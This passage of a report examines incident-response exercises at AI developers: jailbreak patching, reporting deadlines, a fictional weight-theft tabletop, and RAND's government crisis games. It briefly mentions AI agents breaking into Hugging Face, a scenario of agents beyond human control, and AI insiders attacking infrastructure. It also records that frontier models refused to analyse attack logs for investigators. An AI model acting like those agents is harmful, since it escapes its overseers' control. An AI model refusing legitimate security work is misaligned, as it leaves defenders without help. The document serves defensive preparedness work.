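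The jailbreak scenario has more steps. Anthropic (2026) still lists its October 2024 plans for dealing with a new jailbreak on its page about the policy. Staff would first try to patch it. If they could not do so immediately, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety rules and pass unclear cases to human reviewers. Version 2.2 adds harsher measures, such as substituting a weaker model in one subject area or withdrawing the model entirely. Anthropic said it would choose the interim measure that changed least for customers among those that met its safety criteria. That is reasonable, but it works only if somebody can tell quickly whether the milder measure has stopped the misuse. An exercise could test this by having the jailbreak reappear in a slightly different form an hour after the patch.

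Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists eight governance measures, none of which is an exercise. Its changelog does not mention that the promise was dropped. The entry for version 3.0, of February 2026, calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate explanation. OpenAI was more open, since it announced what it was giving up.

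Anthropic may have kept the promise elsewhere, because it covers some legal duties, such as those under California law, in separate compliance documents. It can also hold exercises without promising to. But the policy no longer contains the commitment, which outsiders could have checked. Both versions provide for an outside reviewer to examine, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Under version 2.2, the reviewer could have asked to see the date and after-action report of an exercise, but version 3.4 gives the reviewer no such commitment to check.

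The rewrite also changed one of the decisions Anthropic had meant to practise. Under version 2.2, a pause depended on Anthropic's own tests and safeguards. Version 3.4 ties the promise to delay partly to what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a model that can largely automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

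This would be a harder exercise than the old one. The injects would be about competitors, such as a rumour of a rival's training run or a leaked test score, and the players would have to decide how good the evidence must be before they stop, or start again. People who want to go on will find a rumour more convincing than people who want to stop will, and it would be better to discover that in an exercise than in a real crisis.

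### Workshops are not rehearsals

Other developers' policies also deal with emergencies, but they do not always use "exercise" to mean a rehearsal. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 describes threat-modelling exercises, in which experts work out how somebody might misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. These exercises produce scenarios but don't test how Meta's staff would respond if one occurred.

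Under the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, the company would draw up a response plan once a model's test results reached a warning level. The plan would cover safeguards for the new capability, and the company could not rehearse it until it was written. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 came closer to a conventional emergency plan. If xAI learned of an imminent catastrophe, it would take steps such as alerting the authorities, revoking the accounts involved and, if necessary, temporarily shutting the system down.

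METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Incident responders would call these conditions escalation thresholds, and they work only if people recognise that an incident has crossed one. If a company has never practised this, recognising it depends on whoever is on duty.

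### What the law requires

Since 2025 several governments have required frontier developers to plan for incidents and report them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents also apply to AI companies' networks.

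| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
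| Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for operators of critical information infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators |

The American and European rules call for plans and reports, but none of them appears to require an exercise. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations, in addition to its Preparedness Framework. The new framework refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which tells staff how to judge whether an event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and whom to notify. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its cause, and the company determines whether it must report the incident. Afterwards OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". The framework does not mention drills, so OpenAI evidently reads the Californian and European rules as not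 requiring them.

As written, this covers most of what O'Brien and colleagues asked for in 2023. An exercise would show how the parts work together. For example, OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that hacks another company would seem to fall under both plans. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for legal compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, so one incident could set off two reporting deadlines, handled by different lawyers. If the two companies wrote their reports separately in the first few days, while the facts were still being established, the two regulators might well receive different accounts.

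The definitions differ as well. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The European code gives a developer five days to report a serious theft whether or not anybody is hurt, so a developer might have to report a theft under the code but not under SB 53. Its lawyers should already know this, but the security staff who have to preserve the evidence may not.

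With short deadlines, it also matters when the clock starts. Suppose an analyst suspects at two in the morning that a model has put lives at risk, and her manager agrees at ten. If the company counts from ten, it has given itself eight extra hours on a 24-hour limit. The analyst, the manager and the lawyers would probably settle this in fifteen minutes if they discussed it before the incident.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, in sectors such as energy, finance and telecommunications, to write emergency plans and rehearse them regularly. The requirement applies to an AI company only if the authorities designate it as such an operator.

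A legislature elsewhere could copy the requirement in one sentence, but that alone might achieve little. A company that must show an inspector that its yearly exercise went well has a good reason to choose an easy scenario. It would help to require that someone with the authority to shut down a model take part, and that the company keep a list of corrective actions with names and dates. An inspector could then check whether staff had completed those actions, without having to judge how well they performed during the exercise.

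### What the companies are known to have run

The most direct public evidence is an Axios article of 9 October 2026, *Scoop: AI companies plot "the day after"*, on the companies' preparations for the aftermath of an AI disaster. (RAND's "Day After" exercises are a separate project.) OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it holds preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Axios described was mainly about how to brief Congress after a disaster.

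OpenAI's confirmation means that the company either did not give up exercises entirely when it "deprioritized" drills in 2025 or has since resumed them. But it gives outsiders almost no basis for judging the exercises. "Preparedness exercises" could mean a two-hour discussion among policy staff, or a functional exercise in which engineers shut down a copy of a real system. We can infer even less from Anthropic's refusal to comment, since companies often decline to discuss their security.

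The attention to Congress makes some sense, because legislators might write a law within weeks of a disaster and would depend heavily on the developer for the facts, as the officials at Reston did in 2024. But the briefing comes after the decisions that determine how bad the disaster is. A company that practises the briefing and neglects the shutdown will be prepared mainly for the stage when it can do the least to limit the damage.

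Neither company's policies contain the date, scenario or findings of an exercise it has run. Both companies can be frank about other subjects. Anthropic, for example, admits on the page about its policy that it finished one round of safety tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that publishes such details could presumably also disclose that it had held an exercise on stolen weights.

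### The case for publishing a summary

Companies have good reasons to keep after-action reports private. A report showing that nobody on the night shift can revoke access to the model weights is useful to a thief until the company fixes the problem, and a detailed scenario about a biological attack might be useful to an attacker for much longer. Participants also speak more freely when they don't expect their mistakes to be published. A company's lawyers will add that a plaintiff would ask for a written list of known weaknesses after an accident. They might advise against writing the list at all, which would be worse than keeping it secret.

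Secrecy also has drawbacks. Developers face many of the same problems, and each will discover them separately if nobody shares what went wrong. Governments cannot tell which companies are ready, and the public cannot distinguish a company that has rehearsed a shutdown several times from one that has only written a page about it.

Most of the objections apply to the full report and only weakly to a short summary. In a summary, a company might say that 18 people, including the chief operating officer, spent four hours in March rehearsing the response to a theft of model weights, that they found seven faults in the plan, and that staff had corrected six of them by June. A thief would learn very little from this, but customers and regulators would learn that the exercise took place, that someone senior attended and that the company acted on the results.

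Anthropic's Risk Report is a suitable place for such a summary. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company publishes this report every three to six months, redacts sensitive passages and discloses that it has done so. In some cases it must also show a nearly unredacted version to outside reviewers, who publish their comments. The same reviewers could read the full after-action report and say whether the exercise was difficult enough to reveal faults. That would guard against the main weakness of a published summary, which is that the company chooses the scenario and counts its own faults.

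## Theft of model weights, worked through as an exercise

Anthropic once promised to rehearse a security incident involving its model weights, but no frontier developer is known to have published the findings of such a rehearsal. A company can cancel stolen passwords, but it cannot undo the theft of a model or of medical records. A thief can only read or sell the records, whereas he can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

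He needs little to do so. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists two requirements. He needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 750 words, and he needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which he might work out from the weights themselves. Training a frontier model costs far more, a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

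The thief may be a government. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, but that leading models now offered a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. China could not try Anthropic's Mythos at the time, so it would have had to steal the model to learn what the model could do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise argues that unreleased models are the main concern. A company cannot deter a foreign intelligence service by itself. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring such theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security.

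### RAND's list of threats

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should stop.

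| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

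The *Security Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 forecasting project, describes SL4 attackers as teams of about 100 people with up to $10 million, and SL5 attackers as about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

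Organisers can use the list to choose how the theft happens, and the levels to decide how skilled the thief should be. But the response to a successful theft was outside the scope of RAND's report, so it offers little help with what the players should do next.

Later work also considers theft of the techniques behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them, and an employee could give some techniques away in a conversation. Better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stolen techniques might still help a thief after a stolen model is obsolete. Gekker and colleagues also recommend preparing for cases where the insider is an AI system that attacks the infrastructure it runs on.

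Anthropic's early 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security, with a section on notable controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's reading of a later edition, found that concern about hacking had affected that edition's weight-security appendix too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry protect against even the chief executive, with SL4 as the reference point. This recommendation does not amount to a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4.

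### The setting

The following exercise is an illustration created for this report, and the developer is fictional. The company runs two models in one data centre. Customers use the older model. Only staff can use the newer one, which is much better at finding flaws in software.

The six players are the security lead, the chief executive, the company's counsel, the head of safety, the head of communications and the government liaison. They have about four hours to work through 72 hours of crisis in five turns. The exercise tests whether the playbook names someone for every decision, and whether that person would have the necessary information in time.

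### Hour 0: unusual outbound traffic

At 2 a.m. on Saturday, a monitoring system reports that a server holding model weights has been sending encrypted data to an unfamiliar outside address for three hours. The cause could be a misconfigured backup or a theft. Before they know which it is, the players have to decide whether to cut the data centre's outside connections.

The security lead should be able to cut the connections without anyone else's approval. A sensible playbook might let her do so for four hours, after which the chief executive has to confirm or reverse the decision. At SL4, RAND wants security staff to have the power to refuse when other parts of the company ask them to compromise on security.

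Cutting the connections also cuts off customers, some of whom may depend on the older model for urgent work. A player might suggest limiting how much data can leave per hour instead. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The company needs to have tested them beforehand, because staff won't be able to settle the argument during an incident.

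A good team cuts the connections but leaves the machines running, since a restart would erase evidence in their memory. It copies the logs to a place the intruder cannot reach and notes who decided what, and when. It also records what people saw separately from what they think it means. Otherwise a first guess, such as "it's only a backup", may become the company's official position before anyone checks it.

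The team should also stop using the company's own chat system, because an intruder with access to it could read the plan for removing them. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology in early 2023.

A poor response would be to phone the engineer responsible for the server and ask whether the traffic is his, because if he is the thief, he will then know that the company has noticed it.

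### Hour 9: is the copy complete?

By late morning the investigators have measured the outbound traffic. It amounts to about a fifth of the size of the newer model's weights, but the logs go back only three weeks.

The thief may have the whole model even though the logged transfer was only a fifth of its size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies thieves who compress the weights before sneaking them out. The thief may also have taken the rest before the logs begin. RAND notes that most skilled, persistent intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. An estimate of how long it would take to transfer a full copy out would help here, but the company has to calculate it before the crisis.

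The players now decide whether to act as if the whole model has been stolen. The chief executive makes the decision, because the next steps are calls to the board and the government. She needs the security lead to say how likely a complete theft is, and the head of safety to say what someone could do with the newer model without its safeguards. The second answer determines whom to warn first, which would be software makers if the main danger is hacking, or health authorities and companies that sell synthetic DNA if it is biology.

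Acting on the worst case will be embarrassing if the traffic turns out to be a backup, but waiting is usually worse because it uses up time that other people need to protect themselves. A good team therefore assumes that all the weights were stolen, writes down how confident it is and what evidence would change its mind, and sets a time to reassess. A poor team drafts a statement that it has "no evidence" of a theft, even though its logs could not have shown one.

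The facilitator can make the investigation harder by removing the investigators' AI tools. In July 2026, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to analyse the attack logs, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that running the model on its own machines kept the attacker's data, and the passwords mentioned in it, inside the company. In this exercise, the frontier developer can't use its own models because they run in the data centre that the security lead has just disconnected.

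### Hour 22: a lead on an insider

At midnight the investigators find that somebody used a senior engineer's account to reach the weights. The engineer went on leave on Thursday and is not answering his phone. He may be the thief, or someone else may have stolen his password or be threatening his family. RAND's list covers all three possibilities, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

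Counsel should decide with the security lead whether to suspend the engineer, question him or go straight to the police. Confronting him early gives him time to destroy evidence if he is guilty. If he is innocent, it could ruin his reputation, and colleagues who see this happen may be slower to report their own mistakes.

A good team suspends everyone's access to the weights at once, which protects the weights without singling out the suspected employee. The team also secures his work computer, consults the police before anyone interviews him, and keeps looking for an outside intruder. A poor team announces that it has found the culprit and ends the search.

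How many people investigators must check depends on how many the company authorised to access the weights, a choice it made long before the theft. Investigators can check 20 people over a weekend, but can hardly check 600 in that time. Some of RAND's experts insisted that access be limited to a number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

The facilitator can then reveal that the intruder also used the chief executive's account. She has been approving every major decision since the first morning, and her colleagues now have to ask her to leave the room. The playbook needs to specify who replaces her and who has the authority to tell her to step aside. If it doesn't, finding that gap is enough to justify the exercise.

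By this point the government liaison should have called a government agency. Which one to call is not obvious, given the state of CISA's partnership with AI companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that the two Commerce Department bodies he wants to put in charge of AI incident reports have no power to require those reports. He proposes a standing group on model theft and sabotage, independent of the companies, with playbooks agreed in advance and a way to escalate extreme cases to the National Security Council.

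In the exercise, the liaison reaches the FBI, and an agent asks the company to leave the engineer's account open for two days so that investigators can see who uses it. The FBI wants to identify the thief, who may have other targets, while the company wants him out before he takes anything else. Counsel has to establish whether this is a request or an order. If it is a request, the chief executive or her replacement decides. A good answer might be to keep the account open until a fixed time but remove its access to anything valuable. It would be poor practice for the security lead to agree over the phone and forget to tell the colleague who is closing accounts.

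### Hour 41: a journalist calls

On Sunday evening a journalist says that in three hours she will report the theft of the company's most powerful model. She has the right model but the wrong date. The head of communications drafts a reply, counsel and the liaison check it, and the chief executive approves it.

A denial would contradict what the company has assumed since Saturday morning, and a full confirmation could warn the thief and spoil the FBI's operation. The team could say that it is investigating a serious security incident, has informed the authorities and will give another update at a stated time. It should avoid correcting the journalist's date, because doing so would confirm the rest of her story.

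The call also shows whom the company has failed to warn. Other developers may use the supplier or software through which the thief got in. Lohn adds that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes the companies more attractive to thieves. If the intruder copied that list, the makers of the affected software need to know immediately. However, the theft will not stay secret for long once dozens of companies know about it.

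By Saturday night, a good team will have decided what to share with each outside group. Other developers get technical signs of the intrusion, software makers get details of the flaws in their own products, and officials get an assessment of the stolen model. None of these groups needs to know about the engineer.

A team responds poorly if it reassures the public that no customer data is missing. OpenAI used similar reasoning after its 2023 intrusion. According to ITPro, the company told its staff and board that April but saw no need for a public announcement, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no ties to a government. Whether customer data was taken is a reasonable test for an ordinary breach, but not for stolen weights, because the stolen copy could harm people who were never customers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, also argued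 that a state such as China could just as easily have hacked the same system.

In this turn, counsel also has to say when the European code's five-day reporting period began. If she and the security lead give different answers, the note-taker should write both down.

### Hour 66: a similar model appears online

On Monday evening an unknown group puts a model online. Its answers resemble the developer's, including some odd turns of phrase. The players have to decide whether to say publicly that this is the stolen model and, if so, whether to name a culprit.

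The resemblance might come from distillation rather than the theft. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, without access to that model's weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had done this on an industrial scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted in discussing campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability the copying model gains.

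A close resemblance between the newcomer and the newer of the developer's two models would therefore be much stronger evidence of theft than a resemblance to the older one. Anyone could have distilled the older model by paying for access and asking it enough questions, but outsiders had no legitimate way to question the newer one. If the group has published its model's weights, the developer can download them and compare them with its own, which may settle the matter quickly. If the group offers only a chat window, the head of safety has to compare the models' answers, preferably to questions the company has never published.

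She and the security lead should judge whether the two models are the same. The company will rarely have enough evidence to blame a state for the theft, so it should leave attribution (establishing who took the weights) to the government, which has its own intelligence and would have to deal with the diplomatic consequences. The chief executive still decides what the company says about its own model.

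If the team speaks too soon, it could accuse an innocent competitor and cause a lawsuit or an international quarrel. But the longer it stays silent, the more people can download the model. A good team acts before it has identified the thief. While the comparison continues, it tells the hosting company and the authorities what it knows and how confident it is, and asks for the model to be removed. It also repeats its earlier warnings with more urgency, because the danger no longer comes from a single thief. A poor team spends the evening arguing about whether China was responsible, or withdraws its own models even though people can still download the copy.

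### Public exercises and known thefts

There are hardly any public findings to compare with this illustration. Nexus SecOps' *Operation NEURAL HEIST* is a ready-made script, without results, for an exercise in which a senior engineer steals a $45 million model for a competitor that has offered him a job. It takes three to four hours and involves six to eight people from security, data science, legal and human resources. This group is well suited to investigating an employee, but it includes neither a chief executive nor anyone who deals with the government, and the scenario treats the theft mainly as a commercial loss. Mehta has so far only proposed an exercise about an insider stealing from a frontier developer, which would measure how long the insider went unnoticed, how quickly people assessed the report and how well they disclosed it.

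The most similar exercise with a public account took place in Washington on 8 April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which participants played US agencies and foreign governments. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer, and then saw signs of foreign interference. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual". His remark is consistent with the difficulty of finding the right agency to call, but it is one person's impression of a different scenario. The institute's account doesn't include the teams' decisions.

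No theft of a frontier developer's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed. Earlier cases involved leaks. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024. The distillation campaigns of 2026 were attempts to copy models' capabilities. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but the agencies' warning was not about stolen weights. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

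In the closest recent incident at a frontier developer, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without filters that block dangerous biology. An exercise that opens with a working alarm doesn't test detection, which failed in this incident. The organisers could run it a second time without the alarm, starting with the journalist's call.

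## A company announces a dangerous capability: RAND's exercises for the US government

When an AI developer reports a theft or a dangerous discovery to the US government, the officials who have to respond know less about the problem than the company does. RAND's "Day After" exercises simulate their response. In most of the published scenarios, participants play the members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the AI company appears only in the script.

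### The "Day After" format

RAND developed the method long before modern AI. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In 1995 the Pentagon asked RAND for help with another new problem, attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs of an exercise in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries worked through a conflict with Iran that threatened Saudi Arabia. The players widely agreed that the government first needed to put one office in charge, inside the president's executive office, and have it work closely with industry. AI developers today still have trouble finding out which government office is in charge.

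*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the current version of the exercise using one of its scenarios, Robot Insurgency, which concerns AI agents beyond human control. All of RAND's reports on these exercises share that main title. An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND chooses for their careers, knowledge and experience of institutions. They don't have to prepare. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each participant speaks for an office, such as the Defense Department, but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds the post.

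The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the participants on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes their questions. The participants then discuss courses of action drawn up by their fictional staff and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed and advise the president again. Because RAND writes the staff's options, participants are less likely to recommend a response that the designers did not think of.

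Dedicated note-takers record the discussion, and RAND sorts the notes from several runs under three headings. "Key issues" are the questions participants had to answer before they could choose a response, such as who was behind an attack. "Capabilities" are what they wished the government had, such as a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model. "Playbooks" are the plans they wished somebody had already written.

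A company's tabletop exercise normally tests an existing plan, while RAND's exercises start without one and produce a list of plans to write. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are so uncertain that the government will probably develop policy mainly through crises rather than in advance, and they want officials to have tools ready when one comes. That is plausible for much of what might happen, but Congress could settle some of the basics before a crisis, such as whether officials may test a company's model before its release.

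The short format allows RAND to repeat the same scenario with many different groups. A concern that several groups raise is less likely to reflect the preoccupation of one talkative participant. By October 2025, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 people per run, according to Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND. By mid-2026, the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the exercises, put the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of them, which used a scenario about an AI-designed virus and had 119 participants. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have also used the format.

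RAND pays for the work from its own income and from gifts. The donors that Smith and colleagues list include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will require further analysis of more runs, so the early reports mainly describe what participants wanted to know and have.

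### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that its own system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

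AGI has no agreed definition. Some people use the term for AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasise how quickly such a system could become far better than any human. The company in the scenario has therefore claimed both that its model achieved a certain result and that this result amounts to AGI.

Participants realised that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true before they could give sensible advice. China's deadline also implied that money could produce AGI within a year. The government could do little to check this claim directly. It could ask the American company for evidence, but the company wanted help, which gave it a reason to make its result sound impressive.

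Government testers could check the result by finding out whether the model had seen the test questions during training, giving it new tasks of the same kind, and recording how much human help and computing power it needed. With access to the model and the right staff, they might finish in days. They could not settle in that time whether the model counts as AGI, and perhaps never could. It would be more useful to ask what the model can do that matters to the government, such as breaking into the control systems of a power grid.

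Smith and colleagues report that players of Robot Insurgency also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI quickly, but many pointed out that most of the talent works in the private sector. If officials borrow experts from the company, the company is checking its own claim. If they borrow them from a competitor, those experts have a reason to play down the result, and they will see a rival's most valuable secret. A permanent government team avoids both problems, but the government has to hire it before the company contacts officials.

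The participants disagreed about what the government should do if the claim was true. One disagreement was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so gave more weight to options that would help American AI but could make a confrontation with China more likely. They also wanted to move faster than the government's usual procedures allow. Predd and colleagues found that participants' views on how much time was left depended on what they thought AGI was, so their disagreement about speed was partly a disagreement about the definition of AGI.

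Participants also disagreed about which danger was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

The same request from the company could therefore have very different results. One group of advisers might recommend a subsidy, while another might recommend using the company's new model as a bargaining chip in talks with Beijing. A chief executive who expects to negotiate only the size of the subsidy would be badly prepared to respond to the second recommendation.

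Many participants did want to help AI companies. They discussed what was holding the companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw ways to give AI developers access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Sharing classified data would be risky, because a company that had just claimed to have AGI would be a prime target for the state hackers whom RAND in 2024 thought no developer could stop. Training on the data could also put secrets inside the model. A sensible government would require better security before granting access, but improving security would take time that some participants thought the government did not have.

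In this scenario, the government mainly lacked the capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and a framework for dealing with the companies. Girven's account of the six runs also lists rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly among the gaps. A framework might specify which officials may see a company's results, whether the company can share them without losing its trade secrets, and what the government may demand in return for support. Without one, the president's advisers have to work all this out while also deciding how to respond to China.

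### Cyber Surprise

In March 2026 RAND reported on six runs of Cyber Surprise, an exercise in which China has an AI model for hacking that outclasses American defences. The players must decide whether to warn the private companies that own most of the ports, railways and airports an attacker might want to disrupt. The companies can prepare only if somebody warns them, but a warning that reaches thousands of companies will almost certainly also reach China. China would then learn what the United States knows about the model, and perhaps how it found out.

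One compromise is to tell companies what to fix without telling them why. This works if the government knows which flaws the model exploits, but less well if the model keeps finding new ones. Officials would then have to ask companies for expensive general precautions, such as disconnecting equipment from the internet, without giving a convincing reason, and a port owner, for example, may well ignore the request.

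Allies are another difficulty because they use much of the same software. The players in RAND's 1995 exercises generally agreed that the United States should consider sharing its defensive techniques with key allies, but did not propose a specific policy. They also broadly agreed that dramatic measures, such as shutting down a whole infrastructure, would not be an effective defence. They preferred a minimum set of systems that would keep the country running during an attack, but were unsure how to create it. Officials facing a Chinese hacking model would have the same options and less time to choose.

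*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers agree beforehand on how to make such decisions, even though nobody knows exactly what AI will be able to do in cyberattacks, or when. For disclosure, this could mean deciding in advance how serious a threat must be before warning companies takes priority over protecting an intelligence source. Officials who first weigh this during a crisis will probably hear more from intelligence agencies than from port owners, because only the agencies are in the room.

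The next surprise came from an American company, Anthropic, which unveiled Mythos in early April 2026. Defense One (2026) quoted Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, as saying in July that the model could do great damage in the wrong hands and that China was "three to five months behind us". This was one politician's judgement, but it suggests that, unlike in the scenario, a developer that discovers a capability knows about it first and can give defenders a head start, which would be a few months on McCaul's estimate.

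The developer then faces a similar dilemma. If it lets only a few software makers use the model, they can repair their products quietly, but everyone else remains exposed and may later ask why they were left out. Telling the public what the model can do will lead more people to prepare, but it will also show competitors that the capability is within reach. Government advice would help the developer because officials may know which systems foreign hackers are already attacking.

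### When business and civil-society leaders play

In another RAND scenario, players took the roles of business and civil-society leaders rather than the president's advisers, and dealt with problems that AI had caused. RAND reported on it in April 2026, and this description comes from Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a page on a public discussion site.

The concerns in these exercises were more domestic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines the Business and Civil Society scenario with one called Economic Crisis, covering 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could rapidly put entire categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm existing safety nets. They were preparing for a period in which the economy, public trust in institutions and technical control over AI might all fail. Both scenarios are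 about economic and social disruption, so the shift to domestic concerns may be due as much to the script as to the players.

The change of roles still matters to a developer because it brings in people whom Two Moonshots leaves out. A hospital or bank that depends on the company's older model would want to know whether the new one makes its software unsafe. A trade union would ask about its members' jobs. If the company has spoken only to the White House, these people will get their information from the news, and when they first speak to the company they will ask why it didn't contact them.

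Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, give companies more specific advice, based on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises. They suggest that frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes have a separate team for AI risks, formal escalation routes and safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Smaller companies could start with less, such as a named executive in charge of AI and a procedure for a human to override the AI.

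An escalation route is the path a worrying result takes from the engineer who found it to somebody who can act on it. Two Moonshots begins after the company has decided that its model crossed the threshold, so it doesn't test this route. In a real company, a manager who thinks the test is faulty might hold the result for a week. The government would lose that time without knowing it, and an exercise that starts at the White House won't reveal the delay.

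Cibralic and colleagues also want large customers, investors and insurers to reward developers that manage risks well, for instance by including safety requirements in contracts. A developer might then have to answer to an insurer before any government official contacts it. The research drew on several kinds of evidence, so these recommendations did not come from the exercises alone. The advice takes little effort to follow, and a company could test most of it in an afternoon.

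### What a developer could prepare

Two Moonshots does not show whom a developer should call, because the company's request has already reached the president's advisers when the second turn begins. A real developer would have to get its request to them. CISA is not on the White House's new AI task force and has lost much of its old partnership with industry, so the company should not rely on a single contact. It could keep the names of one official who understands the technology and another who can get a decision from the White House, and check every few months that both are still in their jobs. It should also set up a secure way to send sensitive test results in advance, so that the first call isn't spent working out how to send them.

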